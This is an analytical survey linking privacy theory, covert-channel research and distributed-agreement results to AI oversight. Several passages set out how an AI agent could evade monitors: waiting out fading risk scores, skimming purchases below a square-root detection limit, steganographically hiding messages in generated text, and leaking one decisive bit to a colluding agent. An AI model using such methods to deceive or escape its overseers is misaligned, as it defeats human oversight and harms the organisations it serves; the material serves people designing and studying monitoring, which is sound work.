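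*Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) considers a filter that counts the privacy loss that actually occurred instead of the worst possible loss. Small risks accumulate if the filter allows every answer whose chance of exceeding the remaining budget is at most δ. Suppose each answer publishes the entire dataset with probability 0.00001 and otherwise reveals nothing. The filter would allow every answer until the leak occurs, so a leak becomes more likely than not after about 69,000 answers and is eventually certain. The paper avoids this by setting a maximum number of rounds and keeping their combined risk within δ. An overseer who plans to stop a system after its first serious incident has the same problem if they accept a small chance of an incident at every step.

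### Every verdict reveals something about the test

An overseer who evaluates an AI system usually keeps a private set of test cases and reports results computed from it, such as the share of cases the system handled safely. If developers or a training process change the system in response, later versions can fit those particular cases better without becoming safer in general. Here the overseer has the secret to protect, so the privacy theorems apply without the role reversal that traffic analysis required.

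Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions with hidden answers, and a developer submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees only their scores. The developer then reverses every sheet that scored below half and combines the sheets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test. With 1,000 random sheets it will score about 79%, although it would still average 50% on fresh questions. This process has two rounds, because only the last submission depends on earlier scores. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) gives the corresponding general bound. If an evaluator reports plain averages from n test cases and the queries (here, submitted sheets) come in two or more rounds, the error after k queries is at most on the order of √(k/n).

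Without such feedback, a test can be reused many more times. If all the submissions are fixed in advance, an evaluator needs about 2,600 cases to estimate 10,000 scores to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 3,500 cases to estimate a million.

Differential privacy reduces this difference. If a reported score hardly depends on any single test case, nobody can use it to fit the peculiarities of the test set. By adding suitable noise, an evaluator can answer about n² adaptive questions instead of about n. Hardt and Ullman (2014) and Steinke and Ullman (2015) developed the matching impossibility result. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) states it for "natural" algorithms, whose answers depend only on a question's values on their own sample. The result extends to other algorithms if the attacker encrypts each question so that the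 algorithm can read only those values.

With 1,000 test cases, n² is a million verdicts. A human developer is unlikely to request so many, but an automated training process might. The theorem leaves several ways around it:

- **Few possible cases.** The limit can be exceeded if the set of possible test cases is not too large for the sample, but the known methods take an impractical amount of computation.
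- **Withheld verdicts.** Results that influence neither the system nor its developers do not count as adaptive feedback. It is not enough to keep them from the system itself if developers use them to choose between versions.
- **Fresh cases.** New test cases restore the evaluator's independence, provided they really are new. For correlated samples, even randomised methods can be limited to about n questions, so 1,000 variations on a few templates may wear out much sooner than 1,000 unrelated cases.

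Noise is essential against an attacker with unlimited computing power. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that such an attacker can make any evaluator that uses no randomness fail after roughly n log n questions, where n is the number of test cases. The attacker lists every possible test set and simulates the evaluator's answer for each. It then picks a question on which the answers differ, so that any accurate answer rules out at least a tenth of the remaining test sets. For 1,000 cases, the construction takes about 94,000 questions to force an error above 0.1 with probability at least 90%. No real system could list all those test sets. The paper also shows that a deterministic evaluator can still answer about n² questions against an attacker with realistic computing power, if secure pseudorandom generators exist.

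These theorems concern errors in an average, and in this respect they fit AI safety least well. A test accurate to within five percentage points cannot distinguish a system that never causes harm from one that does so in 1% of cases. The sample size needed to estimate even a single average grows as 1/α², where α is the permitted error. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) includes this term in its lower bound, alongside the extra samples that adaptivity requires. An accuracy of 0.1 percentage points therefore requires on the order of a million cases, even without reuse.

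### Reusable holdouts and benchmarks

A reusable holdout is a test set that developers can consult repeatedly, but only through a mechanism that restricts what they learn. Blum and Hardt designed one such mechanism, the Ladder, for competitions. It publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, so developers learn almost nothing from most submissions, and the test set needs to grow only as log k for k submissions. The related sparse vector technique adds noise to each comparison with a threshold, and the privacy loss depends mainly on how often submissions pass the threshold.

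*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, September 2026) examines whether this works for benchmarks with several criteria. Users may weight accuracy, safety and cost differently, so many more submissions can be best by some user's standard, and each new leader reveals something about the test. With any fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size still grows as log k. But once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of log k, the test size must grow as √k, as in the general adaptive problem. This holds even if the benchmark announces only which model is approximately best.

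Allouah and Duchi also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Much as in the trick with the random answer sheets, they randomly chose which of two models answered each prompt, then used the published scores to build a final combination by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard published an overall score only when it set a new record. The other published a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

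| Feedback | False winners, average | Range across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| New overall records only | 48.5% | 0.8% to 76% |
| Task scores of unbeaten submissions | 95.2% | 88.4% to 100% |

The attack's final combination was a false winner, coming first on the reused test cases but never on the held-out ones. The attack used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others. Ordinary development may be much safer. Allouah and Duchi cite a study of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, and they leave open how often honest developers run into the problem. But that evidence comes mainly from single scores, and a safety evaluation often reports many.

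### When per-task failure rates compound

Repeated use weakens a guard's guarantee even if nobody learns anything from it. If a guard stops harmful behaviour in 95% of tasks and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N tasks is 1 − 0.95^N. That chance first exceeds 50% at 14 tasks. For a guard with a 99% success rate, it does so at 69 tasks, and for one with a 99.9% success rate, at 693.

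The chance of at least one failure across the 14 tasks depends heavily on how the failures are related. If the guard has one blind spot that makes it fail in all 14 tasks or in none, the chance stays at 5%. If its failures never coincide, the chance is 14 × 5% = 70%, which is the upper limit whatever the dependence between them. The analogy with privacy is exact in this respect, because the same sum gives kδ in basic composition. Advanced composition does not reduce this sum, because its saving applies to ε, while δ still accumulates as kδ.

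The analogy is loose in other respects. A guard's failure rate has no counterpart to ε, which measures a small loss that occurs with every answer. More importantly, δ is a proven limit for every dataset and observer, while a figure such as 95% usually comes from a particular set of test tasks. An adversary who can choose the tasks, or learn from earlier attempts, may succeed much more than 5% of the time. A privacy filter can also calculate the privacy loss from each answer, whereas an overseer may not know that a guard has failed.

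Measured failure rates need not follow the formula either. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) ran a language-model agent through series of tasks while an outside adversary tried to subvert it. With standard safeguards that reset after each task, the adversary succeeded in 2.9% of five-task series and 6.2% of ten-task series. If failures were independent and occurred at a constant rate, the adversary would have succeeded in about 11% of 20-task series, but the figure remained at 6.2%. When failures are not independent, the formula gives a valid lower limit only if the chance of failure on each task stays above some fixed level, whatever happened in earlier tasks.

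Wu and colleagues also prove a result that does not depend on compounding. It applies to a monitor that examines each task separately and keeps no record between tasks. If everything the monitor observes across the series has the same distribution in the harmful and harmless cases, its detection rate must equal its false-alarm rate, no matter how capable it is. This is the detector bound with a total variation distance of 0. Their adversary is an outsider rather than the AI system itself, but the argument applies to both because it depends only on what the monitor observes.

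A monitor can sometimes detect a harmful agent over a series of tasks even if each task looks harmless on its own. Suppose that a harmless agent requests the same one of two keys, A or B, in both of two tasks, while a harmful agent requests one and then the other. Any single request is equally likely to be for A or B, whichever agent makes it. A monitor with no memory can still flag every request for A, which catches all the harmful agents and half of the harmless ones. A monitor with memory can compare the two requests and make no errors. If the entire series looks the same for both agents, memory does not help, and the overseer needs evidence from outside the monitor's view, such as records of where a piece of work came from or whether someone had already rejected it. Wu and colleagues show that detection can be perfect if this evidence always separates the two cases.

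Their remedy is to keep such evidence from one task to the next. A risk score that fades over time is not enough. In their experiment, a warning raised the score to 0.8, each quiet task multiplied it by 0.7, and the system blocked sensitive actions while the score was at least 0.5. After one quiet task the score was 0.56 and every attack failed, but after two it was 0.39 and 97% of attacks succeeded. In general, the number of quiet tasks an attacker must wait through does not grow with the length of the series. When the score instead stayed fixed permanently after a clear rule violation, no attack succeeded after any of the intervals tested.

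Across a wider set of attacks, the full system with persistent memory reduced the attack success rate from 88.4–97.6% to 0.1%, while still completing 96.9% of the target tasks in harmless runs. But the system had no procedure for clearing its permanent warnings. In a separate test of how this lock affected ordinary work, the completion rate over all tasks fell to 0%. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that warnings expire only when someone with verified authority clears them for a specific purpose.

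## How much deviation can stay undetected, and how much harm it can do

Computer scientists have worried since the early 1970s about programs that leak secrets through permitted outputs, as an agent might through the wording of a daily report. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The confinement problem is how to keep the program from sending that data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer can use the wrong results as evidence to demand compensation, but if it leaks the data, there is usually no sign of it.

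### Channels nobody intended

The program could save the data in a file that its owner can read, but an operating system can prevent this fairly easily. Other routes are harder to close. The owner has to receive a bill, and the program might encode information in the amount. The program can also slow the whole computer slightly, which another program can detect. Lampson used the term "covert channels" for routes like this one, which nobody meant for communication. They may be slow and noisy, but they can carry data reliably if the program has any effect on the computer, however small.

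Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything that enters such a channel. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the owner can only accept or reject it. To prevent leaks through the computer's speed, the operating system forces the program to behave as the customer specified, even if this means slowing it down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. Lampson thought that designers could block every channel they had listed, but doubted that they could rigorously identify every channel "in any system of even moderate complexity". The paper does not prove that confinement is impossible.

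Blocking a channel can hurt performance, so for customers who can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting each channel's capacity instead. Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably. *The Rainbow Books*, a series of US government guides to computer security, explain how blocking hurts performance. If programs share memory, one program can signal to another by using it up. Giving each program its own fixed portion closes the channel, but some portions then sit idle while other programs run short, and performance can fall significantly.

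In the guides, the calculated capacities of two channels in Secure Xenix, an operating system of the time, are about 48 bits per second and 0.5 bits per second. A 128-bit encryption key would leak in about three seconds through the first channel and four minutes through the second. A one-gigabyte database would take about five years to leak through the first and 500 through the second. Limiting capacity therefore protects large secrets much better than small ones.

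Closing a covert channel can also make a system less reliable. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) describe a payroll database with a secret part and a less secret part. When the less secret part sends a request, it needs an acknowledgement, but the secret part could leak information through the timing of its reply. A filter that blocks all replies closes this channel, but then the less secret part cannot know whether its request arrived, and might reset an employee's hours before the payroll program has read them. Moskowitz and Kang argued that for reasons like this, many practical systems can never fully eliminate covert channels.

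### The square-root law

If some leakage is unavoidable, we need to know how much can go unnoticed. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) answers this for radio. Alice may be sending a message to Bob, and a warden, Willie, tries to detect whether she is. Bob and Willie both receive her signal through normally distributed random noise at a constant level. Let n be the number of times Alice can use the channel.

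Alice can send on the order of √n bits while keeping the sum of Willie's false alarm and miss rates as close to 1 as she likes. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases either Willie detects her almost without error or Bob can't read the message reliably.

The first half of the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob share a long enough secret and that Alice knows a minimum level for Willie's noise. Willie may know everything about how they communicate except the secret. The second half holds no matter how long the secret is. Willie only needs to compare the average power he receives with a threshold, but he has to know the normal noise level to set that threshold.

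A simpler example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company. The prices it pays are independent and normally distributed around a known fair average, with a standard deviation of $100. The agent then starts overpaying an accomplice by the same small amount each time. Let θ be this amount in standard deviations, so a $2 overpayment means θ = 0.02.

After n purchases, the overpayment has added nθ to the total, while chance typically moves the total by about √n in either direction. The overseer's ability to notice depends on the ratio of the two, θ√n. The usual measure of the evidence is relative entropy, the average logarithm of how much likelier the observations are under one hypothesis than under the other. Here it is

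D = nθ²/2

A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), so

TV ≤ θ√n/2

If this distance is at most 0.1, the detector bound implies that the overseer's two error rates sum to at least 0.9. The agent can stay within that distance by keeping θ at or below 0.2/√n. Its total overpayment, nθ, can then reach 0.2√n, which is 2 standard deviations for 100 purchases, 20 for 10,000 and 200 for 1,000,000. An exact calculation for the normal distribution raises this limit slightly, to about 0.25√n.

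The agent can divert $200 over 100 purchases, $2,000 over 10,000 and $20,000 over a million. The amount it can safely take per purchase therefore falls from $2 for 100 purchases to 2 cents for a million. If it kept taking $2, the overseer's error rates would add up to about 32% after 10,000 purchases and practically zero after a million. The total diverted can still grow without limit, just as a publisher using advanced composition can give ever more answers within a fixed privacy budget by making each one less revealing.

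This limit applies to an agent that takes the same amount every time. The same error rates allow for an agent that is honest in nine deployments out of ten and steals openly in the tenth. The overseer would notice the theft, but perhaps only after the money was gone.

Bash and colleagues' theorem limits information instead of money. The sender, Alice, uses a secret shared with the receiver to avoid adding a constant bias to the readings of the observer, Willie. Without the secret, Willie can't tell which readings should be higher and which lower, so he can only look for extra variation. Over n uses of the channel, his evidence grows as n times the square of the signal's power, so Alice must reduce the power in proportion to 1/√n to keep the evidence from growing. A weak signal carries information in proportion to its power, so n uses carry on the order of n × 1/√n = √n bits.

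### Knowing what normal looks like

The purchasing example assumes that the overseer knows the fair average. Suppose instead that the true average is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 below the overseer's estimate to $10 above it, and that the overseer has no separate way to measure it. An agent that adds $2 to every price shifts this range to between $8 below and $12 above the estimate. The two ranges overlap by 90%, so the overseer's error rates add up to at least 0.9 even after an unlimited number of purchases.

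| Purchases | Undetected total, average known | Undetected total, average uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | at least $200 |
| 10,000 | $2,000 | at least $20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $20,000 | at least $2,000,000 |

Researchers have found the same difference in radio. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (2017) describes earlier results in which the number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to n, on channels that would otherwise allow only √n, if the noise level is random, constant during the communication and unknown to the warden. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) adds that the achievable rate approaches zero as the permitted chance of detection approaches zero. Similarly, the purchasing agent would have to halve its overpayment to halve the overseer's best possible advantage.

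A warden may be able to remove this uncertainty by learning the noise level during quiet periods. According to Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, earlier work showed that this restores the √n limit. They therefore studied noise that keeps changing. In their model, a jammer transmits at a new random power in each time slot, without knowing whether Alice is sending anything. Willie can't use measurements from other slots to work out the jamming power in the current one, and Alice can send on the order of n bits even if he uses the best possible detector and knows the statistics of the jamming.

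Sobers and colleagues point out that Willie may have installed the jammer himself for some other security purpose. A company could make a similar mistake with an AI agent if it kept changing the agent's model, tools or suppliers, so that past prices were a poor guide to current ones. A stable period would give the company a useful baseline, but only if the agent behaved honestly during it. If the agent has overpaid since its first day, the company needs prices from another source.

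An overseer who knows more about normal behaviour can reduce the undetected total without changing how it grows. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, considered a hidden signal on top of a public one. Willie receives every piece of information he could physically obtain about the public signal, such as its timing and calibration, and subtracts his best estimate of it. He then looks for a hidden message in what remains. The √n law still holds, but compared with a warden who can subtract the public signal perfectly, the number of hidden bits is multiplied by

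1 + σₑ²/σ_W²

where σ_W² is the variance of Willie's receiver noise and σₑ² is the variance of the part of the public signal that he fails to remove.

If Willie and Bob have equally noisy receivers, and Alice must keep the sum of Willie's error rates at or above 0.9, the formula gives about 200 hidden bits over a million uses when Willie subtracts the public signal perfectly. It gives about 400 if the error left after subtraction is as large as his receiver noise. Better information can reduce this to 200 but no further, because the receiver noise remains. The theorem requires the noise left after subtraction to be normally distributed with known variance. If Willie remains uncertain about that variance however long he listens, the theorem doesn't apply, and hidden bits may again grow in proportion to n.

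### When the sender controls the noise

The square-root law also depends on Alice adding her signal to noise she does not control. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the law for a broad class of digital channels, except those where some mixture of Alice's other signals produces exactly the same distribution of outputs as silence. On those channels, the number of hidden bits can grow in proportion to n. The total variation distance is then zero however long Willie watches, so he never accumulates evidence of her signal.

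A similar limit applies to hiding messages in text or images. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015), an overview of the field, reports that a sender without a statistical model of the cover material can safely change only about √n of its n symbols. A sender who has a complete model and shares a long enough secret key can hide on the order of n bits, because they can replace part of the cover with something statistically identical, whereas a radio transmitter can only add to the noise.

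A language model usually generates words partly at random, using probabilities it calculates itself. An AI system that could use those probabilities deliberately would be much closer to the sender with a complete model than to Alice. The square-root law is therefore a poor guide to how much such a system could hide in text it writes freely. The law fits better when the system doesn't control the cover, as with market prices or delays on a busy network.

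An overseer can try to take away this control by making the random choices itself, much as Lampson's remedy let the customer determine what enters the channel. The system could then hide information only by changing its probabilities, and an overseer who knew what they should be could look for the change. This again requires a baseline, which may be hard to obtain for a system that does work nobody else can do.

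### When one bit is enough

A reliable limit on leaked bits is useful only if it also limits harm, and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that it often does not. An ordinary leaky program does not target the most damaging part of the data, but a strategic program can reason about what its owner would want to know and use whatever capacity remains to leak that part.

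Suppose a company's AI system handles a gigabyte of documents about a possible takeover, and a rival's agent can observe some small detail of the system's output. The rival would profit most from knowing whether the company will bid tomorrow. If the system and the agent can each work out that this is the question that matters, they don't need to use the channel to agree on it, and the answer takes only one bit. A guarantee that at most ten bits can leak would give the company no protection against this, its greatest risk, even if the guarantee held and ten bits is a tiny fraction of the data.

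The square-root law also offers little protection here. Under its assumptions and with the error rates used above, Alice can send Bob a single bit with about a 1% chance of error in fewer than 400 uses of the channel, if Bob's receiver is as noisy as the warden's.

Parts of this argument predate Schroeder de Witt's paper. Moskowitz and Kang described a channel in which each use takes twice as long as the one before. Its long-run capacity is zero, but it carries four bits in the first 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of time. They proposed a "small message criterion", which accounts for how short a damaging message could be and how accurately it has to arrive. Schroeder de Witt also acknowledges research on quantitative information flow, which measures leaks by what an adversary can gain from them. He makes the narrower claim that designers have often treated a limit on leakage as a limit on harm,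 and that this inference fails once the sender can choose what to leak.

According to Schroeder de Witt, the inference is valid if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver do not share enough knowledge to single out a harmful fact without communicating.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact, which is the average number of bits needed to convey it.

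An overseer who worries that a capable system is working against them cannot rely on the first condition. The second is more promising, since the overseer may be able to influence what the systems have in common. Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models tended to settle on the same conventions without discussion. Other work, described in the paper as preliminary, suggests that agents acting independently coordinate more reliably when they have shared materials and repeated contact. Two copies of the same model would presumably coordinate more easily than two systems with different training. But Schroeder de Witt admits that tools for controlling what AI systems know in common are not yet well developed.

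The third condition is easy to meet when the harm is spread over many bits, but much harder when a single fact is enough to do harm. A competitor who wants a whole customer database gains little from a channel that carries half a bit per second. A yes-or-no fact, however, has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely, and only about 0.08 bits if one of them has a probability of 1%. The limit applies to the total leaked across all messages, so a channel that leaks at most a thousandth of a bit per message could exceed 0.08 bits after about 80 messages.

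### Does capability help the hider more?

Schroeder de Witt argues that monitors and the systems they watch do not gain equally from greater capability. Better monitors can interpret messages, test agents and reduce channel capacity, but agents can obscure their messages, authenticate each other so that an overseer can't pose as an accomplice, and use whatever capacity remains to send the most harmful fact. The skills that make agents useful, such as planning, programming and predicting what others will do, also help them hide information and coordinate. The paper supports this with reasoning and a review of other work, but does not measure how either side's success changes with capability.

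The results on hidden signals support part of the claim. An agent might have to be very capable to imitate harmless behaviour perfectly, but once it does, a better monitor will not help. Schroeder de Witt also cites cryptographic methods that a monitor with realistic computing power cannot detect, under certain assumptions about the channel and the agents' shared resources.

But where the square-root law applies, a sender that already uses the channel as well as possible cannot send more than on the order of √n hidden bits, even if it becomes more intelligent. A watcher can still reduce that number by learning more about normal behaviour, as in Ahmadi and colleagues' model. The reduction is far greater if uncertainty about normal behaviour had allowed the number of hidden bits to grow in proportion to n, and the watcher removes that uncertainty. In these cases the watcher benefits from information,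 which a capable monitor may be better at acquiring.

Schroeder de Witt's version of Lampson's example also depends on a weak watcher, a customer who cannot calculate the bill and can only check that it looks roughly plausible. A customer who could calculate the exact amount, alone or with a trusted program, could reject any other bill, which would close the channel as Lampson proposed. This works for tasks with one correct answer, such as calculating a bill or sorting a list, but not for writing an essay or a large computer program, where many versions would be acceptable and the choice between them can carry information. If customers give AI systems more open-ended work, that may favour the hider even as monitors improve.

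An overseer can also alter messages instead of only reading them. The cryptographic results that Schroeder de Witt cites mainly concern passive monitors, and Schroeder de Witt concedes that none of the methods has a general guarantee against a monitor that alters messages. Rewriting every message may disrupt hidden content, but it can also make the messages less useful, and information that depends on meaning rather than exact wording may survive.

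More simply, the overseer can withhold a damaging fact from a system that doesn't need it, or prevent the receiver from acting on the answer. In the takeover example, the company could keep the date of the bid out of the files until the bid is public. A more capable overseer would be better at recognising which facts need protecting. Schroeder de Witt likewise recommends designing systems so that any remaining communication cannot cause unacceptable harm. This may be impossible when the system needs the dangerous fact to do its job.

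## Agreement when some participants lie or fall silent

Each argument so far has involved one watcher and one hider. But many systems divide a decision among several machines so that one failure cannot ruin it, and an opponent may control one of those machines. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) asked how a group of computers can agree on one value, such as the time or a sensor reading, when a faulty computer may report different values to different machines. They proved that it takes four computers to tolerate one faulty one. According to Lamport's later note on the paper, people had generally assumed that three were enough.

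### Three generals and one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the problem of agreement in terms of an army. A commander sends lieutenants camped around an enemy city an order, either "attack" or "retreat". Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order (agreement), and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander gave (obedience).

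The generals communicate only by messenger. Every message arrives unaltered, the recipient knows who sent it, and a general can tell when an expected message has failed to come. A traitor may send anything, or nothing. With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor, consider three scenarios:

| Traitor | What Lieutenant 1 hears | What Lieutenant 2 hears |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "I was told to retreat" | (traitor) |
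| Lieutenant 1 | (traitor) | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "I was told to attack" |
| Commander | Commander: "attack". Lieutenant 2: "I was told to retreat" | Commander: "retreat". Lieutenant 1: "I was told to attack" |

When Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal, so obedience requires Lieutenant 1 to attack. When Lieutenant 1 is the traitor, obedience requires Lieutenant 2 to retreat. When the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully, but Lieutenant 1 hears exactly what it heard in the first scenario, and Lieutenant 2 hears exactly what it heard in the second. Lieutenant 1 therefore attacks and Lieutenant 2 retreats, which violates agreement.

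Longer discussion does not help, because a traitor can keep up the pretence in every later message. Lamport and colleagues warned readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues proved rigorously in the 1980 paper that even an unlimited number of rounds would not be enough.

The result extends to larger groups by simulation. Suppose a method let nine generals cope with three traitors among them. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of three of the nine. If one of the three were a traitor, at most three of the nine simulated generals would be traitors, so the method would still work. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so no such method exists. The same argument shows that no method works for n generals with f traitors unless n > 3f.

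Allowing some imprecision does not help either. Suppose the commander names a time of attack, and loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another. Lamport and colleagues showed that a solution to this would also solve the original problem. The commander says 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settles on 1:10 or earlier attacks, and one who settles on 1:50 or later retreats. A lieutenant whose time falls in between copies the other lieutenant's decision, or retreats if the other is also undecided. Two loyal lieutenants' times are at most ten minutes apart, so one cannot choose to attack while the other chooses to retreat.

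When one of four generals is a traitor, a simple method lets the loyal ones agree. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant, the lieutenants tell each other what they received, and each follows the majority of the three reports, or retreats if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal, a loyal lieutenant has two true reports against at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

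The method works for any n > 3f if the lieutenants repeat the exchange, passing on what others reported hearing from others. The number of messages grows quickly. The paper's formula gives up to 3,024 for 10 generals with 3 traitors, and up to about 3.6 million for 16 generals with 5. *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (Dolev and Strong, 1982) replaced this with a method whose message count grows only as a fixed power of n, but which can take up to about four times as many rounds.

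### What signatures change

Without signatures, neither lieutenant can prove what the commander said. Suppose the generals sign their messages, nobody can forge a loyal general's signature, and everyone can check it. A treacherous Lieutenant 2 can then no longer invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants compare them, see that the commander is a traitor, and both retreat by default. Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures make the problem solvable with any number of traitors.

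This applies to spreading one commander's order. If instead every general starts with an opinion, and the group must adopt the loyal generals' opinion whenever they all agree, more than half of the generals must be loyal. Suppose two of four generals are traitors, and everyone receives the same signed list of two votes to attack and two to retreat. The list looks the same whichever pair is loyal, so no rule based on it can always choose the loyal pair's vote.

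Dolev and Strong proved that even with signatures, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds when at least two participants are loyal. For example, with one traitor and two lieutenants, a single round is too few because each lieutenant hears only from the commander.

1. If a loyal commander orders both to attack, both attack.
2. If a treacherous commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, Lieutenant 1 sees the same order as before and attacks. Agreement then requires Lieutenant 2 to attack as well, despite receiving an order to retreat.
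3. If a loyal commander orders both to retreat, Lieutenant 2 sees the same order as in the mixed case and attacks, which violates obedience.

For larger f, Dolev and Strong built a longer chain of cases. Each case differs from the one before by a single message, and some correct participant cannot detect the difference, so the decision must stay the same. In the last case the sender sends nothing, so the decision cannot depend on the sender's order. The proof holds even if faulty participants only fail to pass messages on.

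Dolev and Strong's protocol needs exactly f + 1 rounds to tolerate f traitors. A lieutenant accepts an order in round k only if it carries k different signatures. An order that first appears in round f + 1 therefore carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is loyal and has already sent it to everyone. With only f rounds, f traitors could pass a second order among themselves and show it to one lieutenant in the last round, too late for that lieutenant to warn the others. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, the protocol requires all participants to work in lockstep and be able to verify each other's signatures.

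Randomness can make agreement faster on average. With 100 traitors, a deterministic protocol needs 101 rounds in the worst case. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds, Expected O(n^2) Communication* describes protocols with signed messages for groups of n = 2f + 1 participants, up to f of them traitors. These take ten rounds on average, however large f is, if the adversary chooses whom to corrupt in advance. The average rises to 16 against a stronger adversary that can choose while the protocol is running.

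### A crashed machine looks like a slow one

All of these protocols need a way to detect when a participant has fallen silent. If a message takes at most two seconds and two machines' clocks differ by at most one second, a message due to leave at noon will arrive by three seconds past noon on the recipient's clock. If nothing has come by then, the sender is faulty. Fischer and colleagues' 1985 theorem concerns fully asynchronous systems, which have no synchronised clocks and no limit on how long a message or a computation may take.

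Two or more machines each start with a 0 or a 1. Even if every message arrives and at most one machine stops, no deterministic protocol can guarantee both that the machines never decide on different values and that at least one of them eventually decides. The only other requirement on the protocol is that both 0 and 1 are possible outcomes, since otherwise the machines could always choose 0.

The proof follows the group's state as messages arrive. A state is undecided if both outcomes are still possible, depending on which messages arrive next. The proof assumes that some protocol works, then shows that the group can start in an undecided state and remain in one forever.

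Suppose first that the starting values always settled the outcome. If we change them one machine at a time, from a combination that leads to 0 to one that leads to 1, then at some step changing the value of a single machine, p, changes the outcome. But if p stops before sending anything, the other machines see the same thing in both cases and must reach the same decision, which contradicts the assumption. So at least one combination of starting values leaves the outcome open.

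Next, take an undecided state and any message m that is waiting for delivery to some machine p. Fischer and colleagues proved that the network can deliver m, perhaps after some other messages, and leave the group undecided. If it could not, there would be two successive states with opposite consequences. Delivering m in the earlier state would settle the outcome as 0, and delivering it just after one further message, m′, would settle it as 1. There are two possibilities:

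- If m and m′ go to different machines, the order of delivery makes no difference. The group ends up in the same state either way, so that state cannot lead only to 0 in one case and only to 1 in the other.
- If both go to p, suppose that p falls silent before receiving either. The others cannot wait for it, because it may have crashed, so they eventually decide. But p may only have been slow. If it now receives m, the outcome has to be 0, and if it receives m′ and then m, the outcome has to be 1. The others have already decided, so one of these is a contradiction.

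The network can therefore keep the group from ever deciding, even if it delivers every message in turn and no machine crashes. The possibility of a crash is enough, because the machines must be ready to decide without hearing from p.

Fischer and colleagues found a protocol that always reaches a decision if a majority of the machines are running and any crashes happen before it starts, even though no machine knows at first which others have crashed. The difficulty comes from a machine that may stop partway through, after its messages have begun to affect the outcome. This problem was already familiar from databases. When several machines had to agree whether to record or discard a transaction, the methods in use all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", during which one unreachable machine could make the others wait indefinitely. Fischer and colleagues proved that every such method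 has one if it is deterministic and does not rely on timing.

### Flipping coins

*Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways in which researchers have avoided the theorem: randomness, assumptions about timing, devices that detect failures, and stronger means of synchronisation between machines. Randomness came first, within months of the theorem's announcement in 1983. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, described a protocol that reaches agreement with probability 1 if fewer than half of the n machines crash. Each round has three steps:

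1. Every machine sends its current value to all the others and waits for n − f values.
2. A machine that has received the same value from more than half of the group proposes that value to everyone. Otherwise it announces that it has no proposal. It then waits for n − f of these announcements.
3. A machine that sees more than f proposals for a value decides on it. One that sees at least one proposal adopts the value for the next round. One that sees none flips a coin to choose its next value.

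Two machines can never propose different values in the same round, because each proposal needs the support of more than half the group. If one machine decides on a value, more than f machines proposed it. Every other machine misses at most f announcements, so it sees at least one of those proposals, adopts the value and decides in the next round. If the network keeps the group split, the machines' coin flips will eventually agree.

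Ben-Or's protocol works even if an adversary controls the order of all deliveries and knows everything about the system except future coin flips. But agreement can take a long time because it may depend on the machines' coin flips matching. Ten coins all land the same way only once in 512 attempts on average, and the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of machines, n. If the number of faulty machines, f, is at most on the order of √n, the expected number of rounds stays constant. A version for machines that lie requires n > 5f.

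### Waiting for the network to behave

Most practical systems take the other main route and make a weak assumption about timing. Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer showed in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* that deterministic agreement is impossible, even with a single crash, if either message delays or the relative speeds of the machines have no limit. Real networks usually deliver messages quickly, but not always. A designer could treat any machine that exceeds a time limit as faulty, but if the limit is too short, the protocol may soon count every machine as faulty and then guarantee nothing.

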